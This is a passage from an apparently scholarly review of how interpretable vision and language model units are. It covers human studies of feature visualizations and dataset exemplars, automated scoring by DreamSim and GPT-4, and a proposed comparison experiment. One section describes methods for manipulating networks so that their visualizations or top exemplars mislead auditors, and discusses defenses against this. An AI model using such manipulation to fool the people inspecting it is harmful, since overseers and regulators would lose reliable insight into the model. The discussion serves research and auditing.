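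φ\* = the φ that maximizes the average of a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))) over random transformations τ

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and τ crops the image at random and adds a little noise. The optimization can shift the fine waves but can't strengthen them, so it is much less able to produce static. The method has no penalty weight λ to choose. Fel and colleagues justify keeping the phases adjustable by citing experiments in which people relied more on phase than on magnitude to recognize objects.

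The fixed magnitudes are still a prior, though a much weaker one than an image generator. If a unit responds to unusually fine texture, the optimized image can't contain more of it than the average photograph does. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may sometimes need to depart from the natural range, and that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain the network well.

One study tested MACO with a version of the occlusion task. It analyzed answers from 174 people, after excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each person saw images from the 2017 method, MACO images, MACO images that showed only the regions most important to the optimization, or no reference images. The units were output neurons for 19 classes, such as peacock and broccoli, in three networks.

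Both versions of MACO helped people significantly more than the 2017 method, which was not significantly better than no references. Compared with no references, the partly transparent MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, and the ordinary ones multiplied them by about 2.5. For example, doubling the odds would raise a person's accuracy from 60% to 75%.

The study did not test natural exemplars, so it can't show whether MACO helps people as much as photographs do. Photographs would have worked well, because a few pictures of peacocks immediately reveal which class an output neuron represents. Using output neurons also made the task easier than it would be for most hidden units, because someone who recognizes broccoli in a MACO image only has to find the broccoli in the photograph.

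A pilot for this study shows how much the score can depend on where the squares are placed. Fel and colleagues first placed them as Zimmermann and colleagues had, at the positions that gave the highest and lowest activations. The square that left the activation higher often landed on the background, and people with no references were right 83% of the time. For the main study, the researchers put that square on a different object from the other square, or on a different part of the same object.

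High scores are therefore hard to interpret without a control group. Görgün and colleagues ran a similar study of VITAL with 42 people. For nine hidden neurons in ResNet50, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. The study reported no scores for people without references or with natural exemplars, so the ranking is useful but doesn't show how much any of the methods helped. VITAL's lead is also weak evidence for optimization alone, because the method relies on reference photographs.

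### Correct predictions and useful labels

Participants in these prediction tasks never had to write a label, and a person can make the right choice without being able to explain it. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had picked the correct query, and couldn't tell how they had done it.

A correct prediction can also come from an incomplete understanding. Suppose the references for InceptionV1's unit 4e:55 show cats and cars, and the strongly activating query is a cat. A participant who notices only the cats will choose correctly. Over many trials, that participant would make some mistakes on cars, but each participant saw only one or a few queries per unit. The strongly activating queries came from near the top of the activation range, so the scores provide little evidence about how a unit responds to more ordinary inputs.

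Prediction is only one use for a label. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that their task can't show whether a visualization would help with other work, such as comparing two networks. Someone tracing how one unit feeds into another may need to know whether the first unit detects fur or snouts, even if fur and snouts nearly always appear together in photographs. The occlusion task comes closest to testing this, and the two tools did equally well on it.

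Researchers also tend to use the tools together, as *Feature Visualization* recommends. The condition with five photographs and four optimized images partly tested this, and people in it did no better than those who saw only one kind of image. However, participants in the occlusion study spent only about four to nine seconds on each trial. That is long enough to compare a few pictures, but too short to go back through a unit's photographs and revise a label, as the researcher studying channel 212 did.

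## How feature visualizations can be manipulated or mislead

In the studies by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, people predicted activations better with optimized images than with no reference images, so the images must have carried some information about the units. But the studies averaged results over many units in ordinary image classifiers that nobody had tampered with. They don't establish whether a unit's optimized image has to be related to its response to photographs.

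In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks that classify photographs normally but have feature visualizations unrelated to what their units do. They also tested an unaltered network for a milder version of this problem, and proved that a unit's maximum reveals very little about how it behaves on other inputs.

### One picture for two behaviors

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualizations without changing the unit's behavior on relevant test data. Their formal version is slightly different. If m(u) is the visualization of unit u, a method is unreliable when there are two units u and v such that

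m(u) = m(v), but u and v behave differently

The altered networks are examples of both the informal version, in which one behavior can have two different visualizations, and the formal version, in which two behaviors can share one. In one illustration, a unit that still responds to feathers in photographs now has the same visualization as a unit that responds to donuts.

Feature visualizations can be manipulated because gradient ascent from noise doesn't pass through anything that looks like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from optimized images, including images from partway through the optimization. It classified 99.5% of unseen images correctly. It was just as accurate when they turned off the random shifts and rotations that normally regularize the images, although this made the images look very different. A larger network can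 make the same distinction internally, so a unit can follow one rule for photographs and another for optimized images, and measuring the network's accuracy on photographs tests only the first rule.

Optimized images also activate units much more strongly than photographs do. A computation that matters only at such extreme activations would have no effect in ordinary use, but it could determine which image gradient ascent produces.

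In InceptionV1, Geirhos and colleagues used the difference in appearance to rearrange the class units' visualizations so that each unit showed the picture for another class. They could also make a unit show an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa. Altering the last layer's visualizations lowered InceptionV1's accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet50, they used the difference in activation strength to give all 512 units of a hidden layer nearly identical visualizations without changing the model's accuracy.

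The altered networks also behaved normally on other photographs. The altered InceptionV1 made the same prediction as the original for 99.5% of images in ImageNet-V2, a separate set of photographs with the same classes as ImageNet, and for 98.6% of images in a dataset of objects outside those classes. The altered ResNet50 matched the original on every image in both sets. Its false visualizations also appeared when the optimization started from a photograph instead of noise.

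### Who has to worry about manipulation

Manipulating feature visualizations requires someone who wants to deceive the person looking at them, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this may rarely be plausible. They present the altered networks mainly as a proof of concept. The most likely victim is an outside auditor, such as a regulator examining a model that a company has trained and wants to sell. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization is not a reliable tool for such audits. The risk is much lower for someone studying a network they trained themselves.

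A careful auditor could also have caught these particular networks, because both contain extra components that an inspection of the architecture would reveal. In InceptionV1, the units that feed into the deceptive ones still have their original visualizations, so a researcher who traced the connections backwards would find a mismatch. However, *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) later presented a way to make units show chosen images without changing the architecture, so inspecting the architecture would not reveal the manipulation.

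Geirhos and colleagues expect a contest like the one over adversarial examples, in which each defense works until someone designs an attack to get around it. As one defense, they consider stopping the optimization at a moderate activation, before any computation that depends on extreme values takes effect. But Borowski and colleagues found that stopping early can also remove much of what makes the picture useful.

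### A check on an unaltered network

An ordinary network might also process optimized images differently from photographs without anyone intending it. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in an unaltered InceptionV1, using units in its last layer because each corresponds to a known class. If the optimized image for the cat unit reflects how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do.

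They compared images one layer at a time, using Spearman's rank correlation. For each image, this ranks all the activations in the layer from lowest to highest, and it then measures how well the two rankings agree. A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because any two images have something in common. They therefore rescaled it using two baselines:

normalized similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

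Here s_vis is the correlation between photographs of a class and optimized images for that class, s_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the correlation between photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.30, a cat photograph and an airplane photograph have 0.20, and a cat photograph and the optimized cat image have 0.21. The normalized similarity is then 0.1, so the optimized image resembles a cat photograph only slightly more than an airplane photograph does.

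A full comparison of all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes at random. They made ten optimized images for each class and left out photographs that the network misclassified. The normalized similarity was close to zero throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

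They conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". They accept that an optimized image may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges, but many of the layers with low similarity respond to more complex features, including object parts.

An anonymous reviewer asked whether the optimized images had failed only because they are unusual inputs. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with ImageNet-V2 and the dataset of unfamiliar objects. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in those datasets were still much more similar to each other than optimized images were to ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result, though optimized images may be far more unusual than the photographs in either dataset.

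The low correlation could also come from differences in layout. The correlation compares activations position by position, and the largest layer has more than 800,000 activations. A photograph usually has its subject in one place, whereas an optimized image often repeats a pattern across the whole frame, so the two could activate the same channels at different positions and have a low correlation. The control doesn't address this because both of its datasets consist of natural images, which probably share the usual layout of a photograph. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would help to settle the question, and would be closer to how researchers label channels.

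The result may also be weak evidence about hidden units, the ones researchers most need to label. An image optimized for a unit halfway through the network has fewer layers to pass through, and it doesn't have to represent a whole object. Hidden units have no known class to compare against, although a unit's exemplars could replace the class photographs. The check also covered only one network and the 2017 method.

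Passing the check would not prove that a visualization accurately shows what a unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic image of a cow on grass would pass because it would excite the same earlier units as those photographs, even though the unit does not respond to cows.

### What a maximum leaves open

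The low similarity in InceptionV1 might be due to the particular visualization method used. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also considered a perfect method, which finds the exact inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, along with the values of those activations. They asked how well someone with this information could predict the unit's activation on any other input.

One way to predict a unit's activation is to ignore the two visualization images and always guess halfway between the minimum and the maximum. This guess is never off by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the images can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit, there is another possible unit with the same visualization whose activation on some input differs from the prediction by at least half the range.

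Two imaginary units show why. Suppose that an image is described by just two numbers between 0 and 1, the amount of fur x and the amount of snout y, and that the units compute

f(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y

g(x, y) = 0.1x + 0.9y

The first is mostly a fur detector, and the second is mostly a snout detector.

| Image | Fur | Snout | Activation of f | Activation of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
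| Furry dog's face | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaggy rug | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Snout without fur | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both units have their minimum activation of 0 on the image with neither feature and their maximum of 1 on the dog's face, so a perfect visualization is the same for both. On the rug, however, f's activation is 0.9 and g's is 0.1. Anyone who uses the visualization to predict the activation on the rug has to make the same prediction for both units. That prediction will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them, and the visualization doesn't show whether the activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. If the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, the error for one unit would be at least 0.49, almost as bad as the worst error from always guessing 0.5.

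(Geirhos and colleagues' proof treats a two-input function of this kind as fully recoverable whenever its minimum is at (0, 0). The functions f and g are counterexamples, but the slip makes the problem look smaller than it is.)

Very few kinds of function can be recovered from their minimum and maximum alone. A constant function can be recovered exactly because its minimum and maximum are equal, and so can a straight-line function of a single input, because two points determine a line. With two or more inputs, even a weighted sum like f can be ambiguous. Knowing that a function is convex, meaning that it curves only upwards, still leaves an unavoidable error of at least a quarter of the range.

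A limit on how quickly the activation can change helps a little. If the activation can't change much between nearby inputs, an input close to the maximum must also have a high activation. In one dimension, this lets someone reliably tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum only if the steepest permitted slope is less than twice the average slope between those two points. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples tend to have lower limits. Geirhos and colleagues still manipulated the visualizations of one such network, a version of ResNet50, and its accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

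### Worst cases and real units

The theorem is about guarantees, so it needs only one bad case for each visualization. It doesn't show that trained networks contain many such cases. Geirhos and colleagues do include networks trained to minimize average error, but they require only that some training data, which might look nothing like ImageNet, would produce each rival function. These functions are simple enough for a network to learn, but nobody knows how often training on real photographs produces them, and Geirhos and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

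The prediction studies suggest that real units are often less troublesome. Borowski and colleagues gave people an easier version of the task of judging whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, and people who saw optimized images did much better than chance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because people may happen to interpret the images in a way that suits the units they saw. Geirhos and colleagues object that nobody can know in advance whether that interpretation will suit a new unit.

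That is true of any single unit, but success on a random sample of a network's units is still evidence about the rest. People rely on many instruments without proof that they are reliable, as long as the instruments have worked in similar conditions. This evidence doesn't apply to a network that someone had a reason to alter, or to one trained very differently.

Actual feature visualizations also reveal more than the location of a maximum. Most methods use some kind of regularization, which can separate units that share a maximum. Suppose a researcher optimizes images for f and g with a penalty on large values:

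R(x, y) = 0.5(x² + y²)

The best image for f is now (0.9, 0.1), almost all fur, and the best image for g is (0.1, 0.9), almost all snout. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularization could make weighted sums like these predictable. But units in a deep network are far more complicated than weighted sums, and researchers usually choose regularization to get clear pictures, without checking whether it helps tell units apart.

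If simple functions are easier to recover, people should find the simpler units of a network easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units for which another study had measured how well people could predict activations. They started the optimization from photographs that activated each unit and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. People predicted activations better for units whose gradient turned less at the start, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and their scores. The correlation was weaker over the full 512 steps, and there was almost none when the researchers used a different measure of how straight the path was. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary.

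### Whether exemplars have the same weakness

Dataset exemplars also show only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. If the strongest images in a dataset are all furry dogs' faces, f and g will have the same exemplars. A longer list doesn't necessarily help. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their ten highest points and still behave very differently close to them. Exemplars are therefore also unreliable under the researchers' formal definition.

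Dataset exemplars are harder to manipulate than optimized images. A unit's activations on a dataset completely determine its exemplars, so changing them requires changing how the unit responds to some of those images. Someone can change a unit's optimized image while keeping its response to every photograph the same.

A small change to a network can be enough to replace a unit's top exemplars, since exemplars are a tiny part of a dataset. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) altered the top exemplars of a network's units with hardly any loss of accuracy. The new exemplars still accurately show what activates each altered unit most, but they mislead people who assume that a unit's strongest responses are typical of what it contributes to the network.

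Exemplars pass the check on earlier layers almost automatically because they are natural images. This is an advantage over feature visualizations, which the network may process in an unusual way, but passing the check doesn't show which part of the photograph matters.

A sample from the whole range of activations shows more about a unit than its peaks do. In the example of f and g, one photograph of a shaggy rug is enough to tell the two units apart, and it would rank well below the top images for g. Random samples also support a kind of guarantee that the theorem doesn't rule out. Suppose a researcher uses a label to predict whether a unit's activation will be above or below some level, and is right for all of 300 random photographs. However complicated the unit is, she can then be 95% confident that the label gives wrong predictions for less than about 1% of photographs from the same source.

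Unlike the theorem, which concerns the worst possible input, the guarantee concerns how often the label is wrong. It can be nearly useless for a unit that rarely fires, because always predicting no response would be right almost every time. The sample therefore has to include many inputs that strongly activate the unit, and inputs that fit the label but might not activate it.

The cutoff used to choose those strong activations may also change what a unit seems to respond to. Zhou and colleagues point out that when strong activations are rare, most of the images above a cutoff are only just above it. For example, if the number of images halves with each extra unit of activation, half of the images above 12 will have activations between 12 and 13, so a slightly higher cutoff would exclude many of them.

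In an artificial two-dimensional example, they compared a cutoff with the gradual weighting their sampling method uses, adjusting both to give the same average activation. At the highest activation level they tried, a small increase in the target activation changed the selection almost twice as much with the cutoff as with gradual weighting. The gradually weighted samples also stayed closer to the original distribution. On real images, the difference will depend on how a unit's activations are distributed.

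### Defenses and newer methods

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to come up with ideas about a unit, and other methods to confirm them. They also advise always looking at dataset samples alongside the visualizations, but warn that even the combination may not be reliable.

Bareeva and colleagues tested whether comparing a feature's visualization with its top-activating images can reveal manipulation. They altered one network so that the visualization of ResNet50's "wolf spider" unit resembled a Dalmatian, and another, based on CLIP, so that the visualization of an "assault rifle" feature resembled a penguin. About 72 of the spider unit's top 100 test images stayed in the top 100 after the change, as did about 91 of the rifle feature's. None of the rifle feature's top 100 showed a penguin, so an auditor who saw a penguin beside photographs of rifles would know something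 was wrong.

The spider unit would have been harder to check quickly, because the one Dalmatian among its top 100 images ranked first. An auditor who looked only at that image would have taken it as confirmation of the false visualization, but the rest of the top nine would have exposed the problem.

Comparing visualizations with exemplars works because Bareeva and colleagues deliberately preserved the units' responses to photographs. An attacker who also altered the exemplars might escape detection. Bareeva and colleagues add that their method relies on labeled test data and may work less well on inputs unlike those data. The method also treats the exemplars as correct whenever the two disagree, so it can expose a false visualization but can't show that a plausible one is right.

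Two newer methods change the optimization objective, though their designers did not present them as defenses. One, by Görgün and colleagues, matches the activations of real reference images in earlier layers instead of maximizing one unit. This should raise the similarity that Geirhos and colleagues measured, but a high score would be less impressive for a method that optimizes something so close to it. The method also ignores where each activation occurs, and Görgün and colleagues report that, like competing methods, it has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

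Their method might also resist some of the manipulations, because its reference images would still be correct if the attacker had not changed how the unit responds to photographs. But the protection would come mainly from the exemplars, and altered exemplars would give the method the wrong references. The method is also slow for hidden units, taking two to three minutes per image.

The method that Zhou and colleagues propose addresses the problem in the theorem more directly, because it samples images instead of searching for a maximum. Suppose all combinations of fur and snout are equally common, and the method samples images with probabilities proportional to exp(5f). The samples would average 0.79 for fur and 0.54 for snout. Sampling with g instead would reverse these numbers. A few dozen samples would therefore distinguish the two units, even though they have the same maximum.

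The method is harder to apply to real images because fur and snouts rarely vary independently. If nearly every furry animal in the natural-image prior also has a visible snout, the samples for f and g will look much the same. The prior would then need to include enough furry textures without snouts, such as shaggy rugs, to distinguish the two.

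## Vision and language units judged by examples alone

Researchers have used dataset exemplars on both vision and language models. Results based only on exemplars are therefore a fairer test of whether vision units are easier to understand than language units, because both are studied with the same method.

### Image networks of different sizes and ages

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested nine image networks with the forced-choice task, in which crowdworkers pick which of two photographs activates a unit more strongly. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the others had first trained on 400 million pictures from the web, while most of the nine had trained only on the roughly one million photographs in ImageNet.

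For each network, they picked 84 units by drawing a layer at random and then a unit from that layer. Drawing from all the units at once would have favored later layers, which usually have more units. Thirty people judged each unit, with nine photographs that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly as references. Each participant made 40 choices.

People chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks, which is what they would score if they knew the answer 60% of the time and guessed otherwise. Few differences between networks were statistically significant, though ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored below InceptionV1. The networks' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no clear relation to these scores. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of ten percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones.

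The 80% figure also depends on very easy queries, drawn from the 200 most and 200 least activating photographs in ImageNet's training set. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two versions of ResNet50 with less extreme queries. Scores fell sharply at the 99th percentile, where one photograph in a hundred activates the unit more strongly, and fell further at the 95th and 85th. The units that people found easiest in the original task did not reliably stay easy.

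One possible reason is that a unit's moderate activations have a different trigger from its strongest ones, so the references show the wrong trigger. The researchers argue against this because the activations of 15 InceptionV1 units formed a single smooth peak, with no separate bump among the strongest activations. This evidence is weak because two overlapping triggers can also produce one smooth peak, and because the harder queries were for ResNet50, not InceptionV1.

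### Replacing the participants with a program

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the forced-choice task. Their program uses DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images are, which its developers had tuned to match human judgments. For a query image q and a set of reference images E, let s(q, E) be the average similarity between q and the images in E. The program works out how much closer each query is to the strongly activating references E⁺ than to the weakly activating ones E⁻:

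d(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It then compares the strongly activating query q⁺ with the weakly activating query q⁻:

p = σ((d(q⁺) − d(q⁻)) / α)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α = 0.16 controls how confident the program is. If d is 0.20 for the strong query and −0.05 for the weak one, p is 0.83. A unit's *Machine Interpretability Score* is the average of p over 20 pairs of queries. (The paper's formula multiplies by α instead of dividing. With cosine similarities, that could never give a score above 0.66, and the paper reports scores of 0.99.)

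The program's scores for individual units correlated with people's scores at 0.80. Because only about 30 people judged each unit, the human scores are noisy, and the researchers estimate that even an ideal measure would reach only about 0.82. They also used the program to predict which 42 untested units in each of two networks would be easiest and which 42 would be hardest. New participants did best on the units predicted to be easiest and worst on those predicted to be hardest.

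This close match supports the suspicion that people can do the task just by matching pictures, since the program does only that and accounts for nearly all the predictable variation in people's scores. The comparison need not be superficial, because DreamSim responds to what a picture shows as well as to its colors and textures. But it doesn't require knowing which part of the picture matters.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. Average scores per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Since much of the best-known work on vision neurons uses InceptionV1, comparing language models with that network alone would overstate how well vision networks typically score.

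A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a unit detects anything useful. Even an untrained ResNet50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to color. Its average score rose to around 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then fell as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colors and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to understand.

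### Language neurons rated by people

The figure of about 35% for ordinary language models comes from an attempt to make neurons easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues replaced the nonlinear function in the MLP layers with a *softmax linear unit*:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

With this function, strong activations suppress weak ones in the same layer. Activations of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), while (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes. This favors representing a feature with one strongly active neuron over spreading it across several.

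The researchers trained ordinary and modified models in five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers, and picked 60 neurons at random from each model. Some of the researchers then rated the neurons without knowing which kind of model each came from. For models of up to 40 layers, they found a plausible rule for about 35% of the neurons in ordinary models and 60% in modified ones. At 64 layers, they found one for 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons in each group, this nine-point difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

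Raters saw the text that activated each neuron most. They did not see text that fit the apparent pattern but failed to activate the neuron, unless some happened to be in the same snippet, so they might not have noticed if a neuron fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The vision participants did see weakly activating photographs, but these came from the bottom of the activation range and may have had little in common with the strongly activating ones.

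Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this. The vision results have a similar weakness, since people's predictions got much worse when the queries were less extreme.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid both polysemantic neurons and the focus on top examples. They trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons, and mainly studied a set of 4,096 features. One of the model's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They argue that the typical feature is interpretable and features are more monosemantic than neurons. According to the later note by Elhage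 and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues looked at examples from the full range of activations.

Bricken and colleagues also explain why a neuron might have several meanings even when the model doesn't need to save space. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model can predict one word with certainty but can only give the other three equal probability, for an average cross-entropy of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model can only narrow the next word to two equally likely options each time, but the cross-entropy is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors this polysemantic neuron.

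The argument applies to any network trained to minimize cross-entropy. Image classifiers are usually trained this way too, so the argument alone can't explain why language neurons would be more polysemantic than vision neurons.

Sparse autoencoders have also had mixed results in vision. In the 2024 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, the units of one InceptionV1 layer already averaged 0.91, and sparse autoencoders brought little or no improvement. In a ResNet50 layer that averaged 0.85, the best sparse autoencoder reached 0.92. Comparing vision neurons with language features, or language neurons with vision features, would therefore mix the effect of the network with the effect of the type of unit.

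### Language neurons scored by GPT-4

OpenAI used GPT-4 instead of human raters to score its labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons. A second copy of GPT-4 predicted each neuron's activations from the label alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 if the label has no predictive value.

Well under 1% of the labels scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI says the vast majority scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes on this work, gives an average score of 0.147 for layer 10, measured on a mixture of random text and text that strongly activates the neuron. Scores on random text alone were generally lower, partly because most neurons rarely fire on it.

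A score may be low because the neuron has no simple meaning, because GPT-4 wrote a bad label, or because the second copy made bad predictions from a good label. OpenAI found that GPT-4's labels were worse than people's, and Atkinson and Feucht report that GPT-4 was also worse than people at predicting activations from a label.

The scores fell sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger language models, but Elhage and colleagues' raters found plausible rules for about a third of neurons in ordinary models of every size. The two teams studied different models, which may explain the disagreement. It may also be that people skimming the text can still find a plausible rule for a larger model's neurons, even though it becomes harder to write a label that predicts their activations.

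OpenAI also searched for directions that would be easier to label than neurons. The search alternated between labeling a direction and adjusting it to fit the label better. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons. Some of this improvement was inevitable because the search maximized the score. Still, the gap shows how much a score can depend on the choice of unit.

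A more demanding test replaces the neuron's real activations with those predicted from its label as the model runs. If the label captures what matters, the model's output should hardly change. OpenAI relied mainly on correlation because this test takes much more computation, and found that the two methods' results agreed reasonably well.

### Three results on three different scales

The main results look as if they could be compared directly, but they answer different questions.

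| Study | Units | Judge | Task | Chance level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | 84 from each of nine image networks, picked by random layer and then random unit | At least 63 crowdworkers per network | Pick the more strongly activating of two photographs | 50% | About 80% correct |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024 | Nearly all units in 835 image networks | Image-similarity program | The same choice | 50% | Network averages of 0.80 to 0.91 |
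| Elhage and colleagues | 60 random MLP neurons from each of five ordinary language models | Three of the paper's authors | Find one rule for at least 80% of the strongest firings | Not measured | About 35% of neurons |
| OpenAI | All 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | Predict each token's activation from a label | Correlation of 0 | Average of 0.147 in layer 10 |

Subtracting 35% from 80% would not show that vision units are 45 points easier to understand. In fact, a single imaginary group of units could produce all three kinds of result. Suppose that 35 out of 100 units have a clear meaning and 65 do not. People make the right forced choice 98% of the time for the clear units and 70% of the time for the others, which they can sometimes match by color or background. Labels have an average correlation of 0.40 with the activations of the clear units, and 0.01 for the rest. The results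 are then:

- share of units with a clear meaning: 35%
- forced-choice accuracy: 0.35 × 98% + 0.65 × 70% = 80%
- average correlation: 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.01 = 0.147

These numbers are invented to match the published results, so they don't show that vision and language units are equally clear. A different group of units could also reach 80% in the forced-choice task even if none of them had a clear meaning.

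Of the three tasks, forced choice is the easiest to pass with an imprecise label because the queries differ so much. Suppose a language neuron fires only on "Wednesday", which makes up one token in a thousand, and its label is "days of the week". Someone using this label to choose between a sentence containing "Wednesday" and an ordinary sentence would almost always be right. But if all seven days are equally common, the label predicts seven firings for every real one. The correlation between predicted and real activations would then be only about 0.38, even if both are treated as either on or off.

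The share of neurons in which raters find a pattern also depends on how strict the raters are and how easily they see patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in 14% of lists of random sentences, but they followed different instructions from the raters behind the 35% figure, so 14% can't serve as its chance level.

A strong response in one corner of a photograph may hardly change a vision channel's average activation, whereas a strong response to a single token can put a snippet at the top of a language neuron's list of examples.

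### Methods that nearly match

Some existing methods could give vision and language scores on a common scale with fairly small changes. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes OpenAI's simulation method and detection as the two dominant ways to score the labels of sparse autoencoder features. Paulo and colleagues used detection to cut the cost by a factor of about 150. In detection, a language model reads a label and decides which text snippets activate the feature. If half the snippets activate it, guessing gives 50%, as in the vision task. However, the language model sees a label, while the vision participants saw photographs.

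Another way to test a label is to generate new inputs from it. Atkinson and Feucht describe one such method for vision and one for language. MAIA is a GPT-4-based agent that runs experiments on vision units. Its labels are scored by generating images that fit the label and checking whether they activate the unit more than unrelated images do. SASC does the same with generated text for language models, and reports the difference in activation, measured in standard deviations. Comparing these scores across units could mislead, because a unit that almost never activates has a small standard deviation, so a few strong responses can give it a very high score. Reporting the probability that a fitting input activates the unit more than an unrelated one would avoid this problem.

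A third option is to score the exemplars without labeling the unit. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts each unit's examples into vectors that represent their meaning. It uses these vectors to estimate how clearly the examples share a theme and whether they fall into several distinct groups. The same calculation would work on vectors from a text model, but text vectors may be closer together than image vectors for reasons unrelated to the units. The Machine Interpretability Score has the same limitation, and its developers left the extension to language models for future work.

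### An experiment that would allow a direct comparison

A direct comparison would need the same kind of unit, judge and question for both networks. Vision transformers contain MLP layers much like those in language models, so researchers could run the following experiment:

1. Pick MLP neurons from a vision transformer and a language model in the same way, by drawing a random layer and then a random neuron.
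2. Record each neuron's highest activation over all the patches of an image or all the tokens of a snippet.
3. Split each dataset in half. Take the strongly and weakly activating references from one half and the queries from the other.
4. Ask the same people to pick the more strongly activating query, using extreme queries in some trials and queries nearer the middle of the range in others.
5. Repeat the task with references from a different neuron, and again with only a label that someone else has written from the correct references.

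The trials with a label prevent people from simply matching pictures or words. Some weakly activating queries should also resemble the references, such as a picture of a hairless dog or a sentence containing "Thursday". Otherwise the labels "dog" and "dog fur" could do equally well.

The trials with the wrong references show how often people choose correctly without any information about the neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes a similar correction, which subtracts people's accuracy without an explanation from their accuracy with one. But a plain difference can mislead when the baseline accuracies are far apart. If the right references raise accuracy from 60% to 80% for vision and from 50% to 75% for language, language has the larger gain, but both gains are half of what was possible. It would be better to report both the gain and its share of the possible gain.

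The experiment should also include untrained networks, since an untrained ResNet50 scored above chance. The same check matters for language models, because sparse autoencoders trained on randomly initialized models can get automatic scores similar to those for trained models. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with sparse autoencoder features from both networks, comparing neurons with neurons and features with features.

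Such a test need not be expensive. A reasonable start would be to follow the 2023 vision study and use 84 neurons from each of the two networks, with 30 answers per neuron. Collecting those answers once with the right references and once with the wrong ones takes 10,080 choices, which would cost about $700 before fees and rejected work at that study's rate of $2.79 for 40 choices. The trials with labels would add to the cost, and text trials would cost more than photograph trials because text takes longer to read. Detecting a difference of five points instead of ten would take about four times as many neurons.

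Some differences between judging images and judging text would remain. A time limit that is comfortable for nine photographs is too short for nine passages, so people should have as long as they want, and their times should be recorded. A neuron that responds to computer code or Korean may also be clear only to people who can read the text. A model that handles both text and images could act as a second judge, though it may be better at one than the other.

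The datasets are harder to match. If a text collection contains many near-copies of the same legal notice, a neuron that fires on that notice will be easy to predict, even if people understand little about the neuron. Removing near-copies would help, and using two or three datasets for each network would show how much the result depends on the choice of dataset.

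## Does the extra tool make vision networks look more interpretable?

Vision researchers have often described the neurons of image classifiers as fairly clear, while language researchers have described theirs as hard to interpret. The argument that tools explain part of this difference goes like this:

1. Researchers studied vision units with both exemplars and feature visualization, but language units mostly with exemplars alone.
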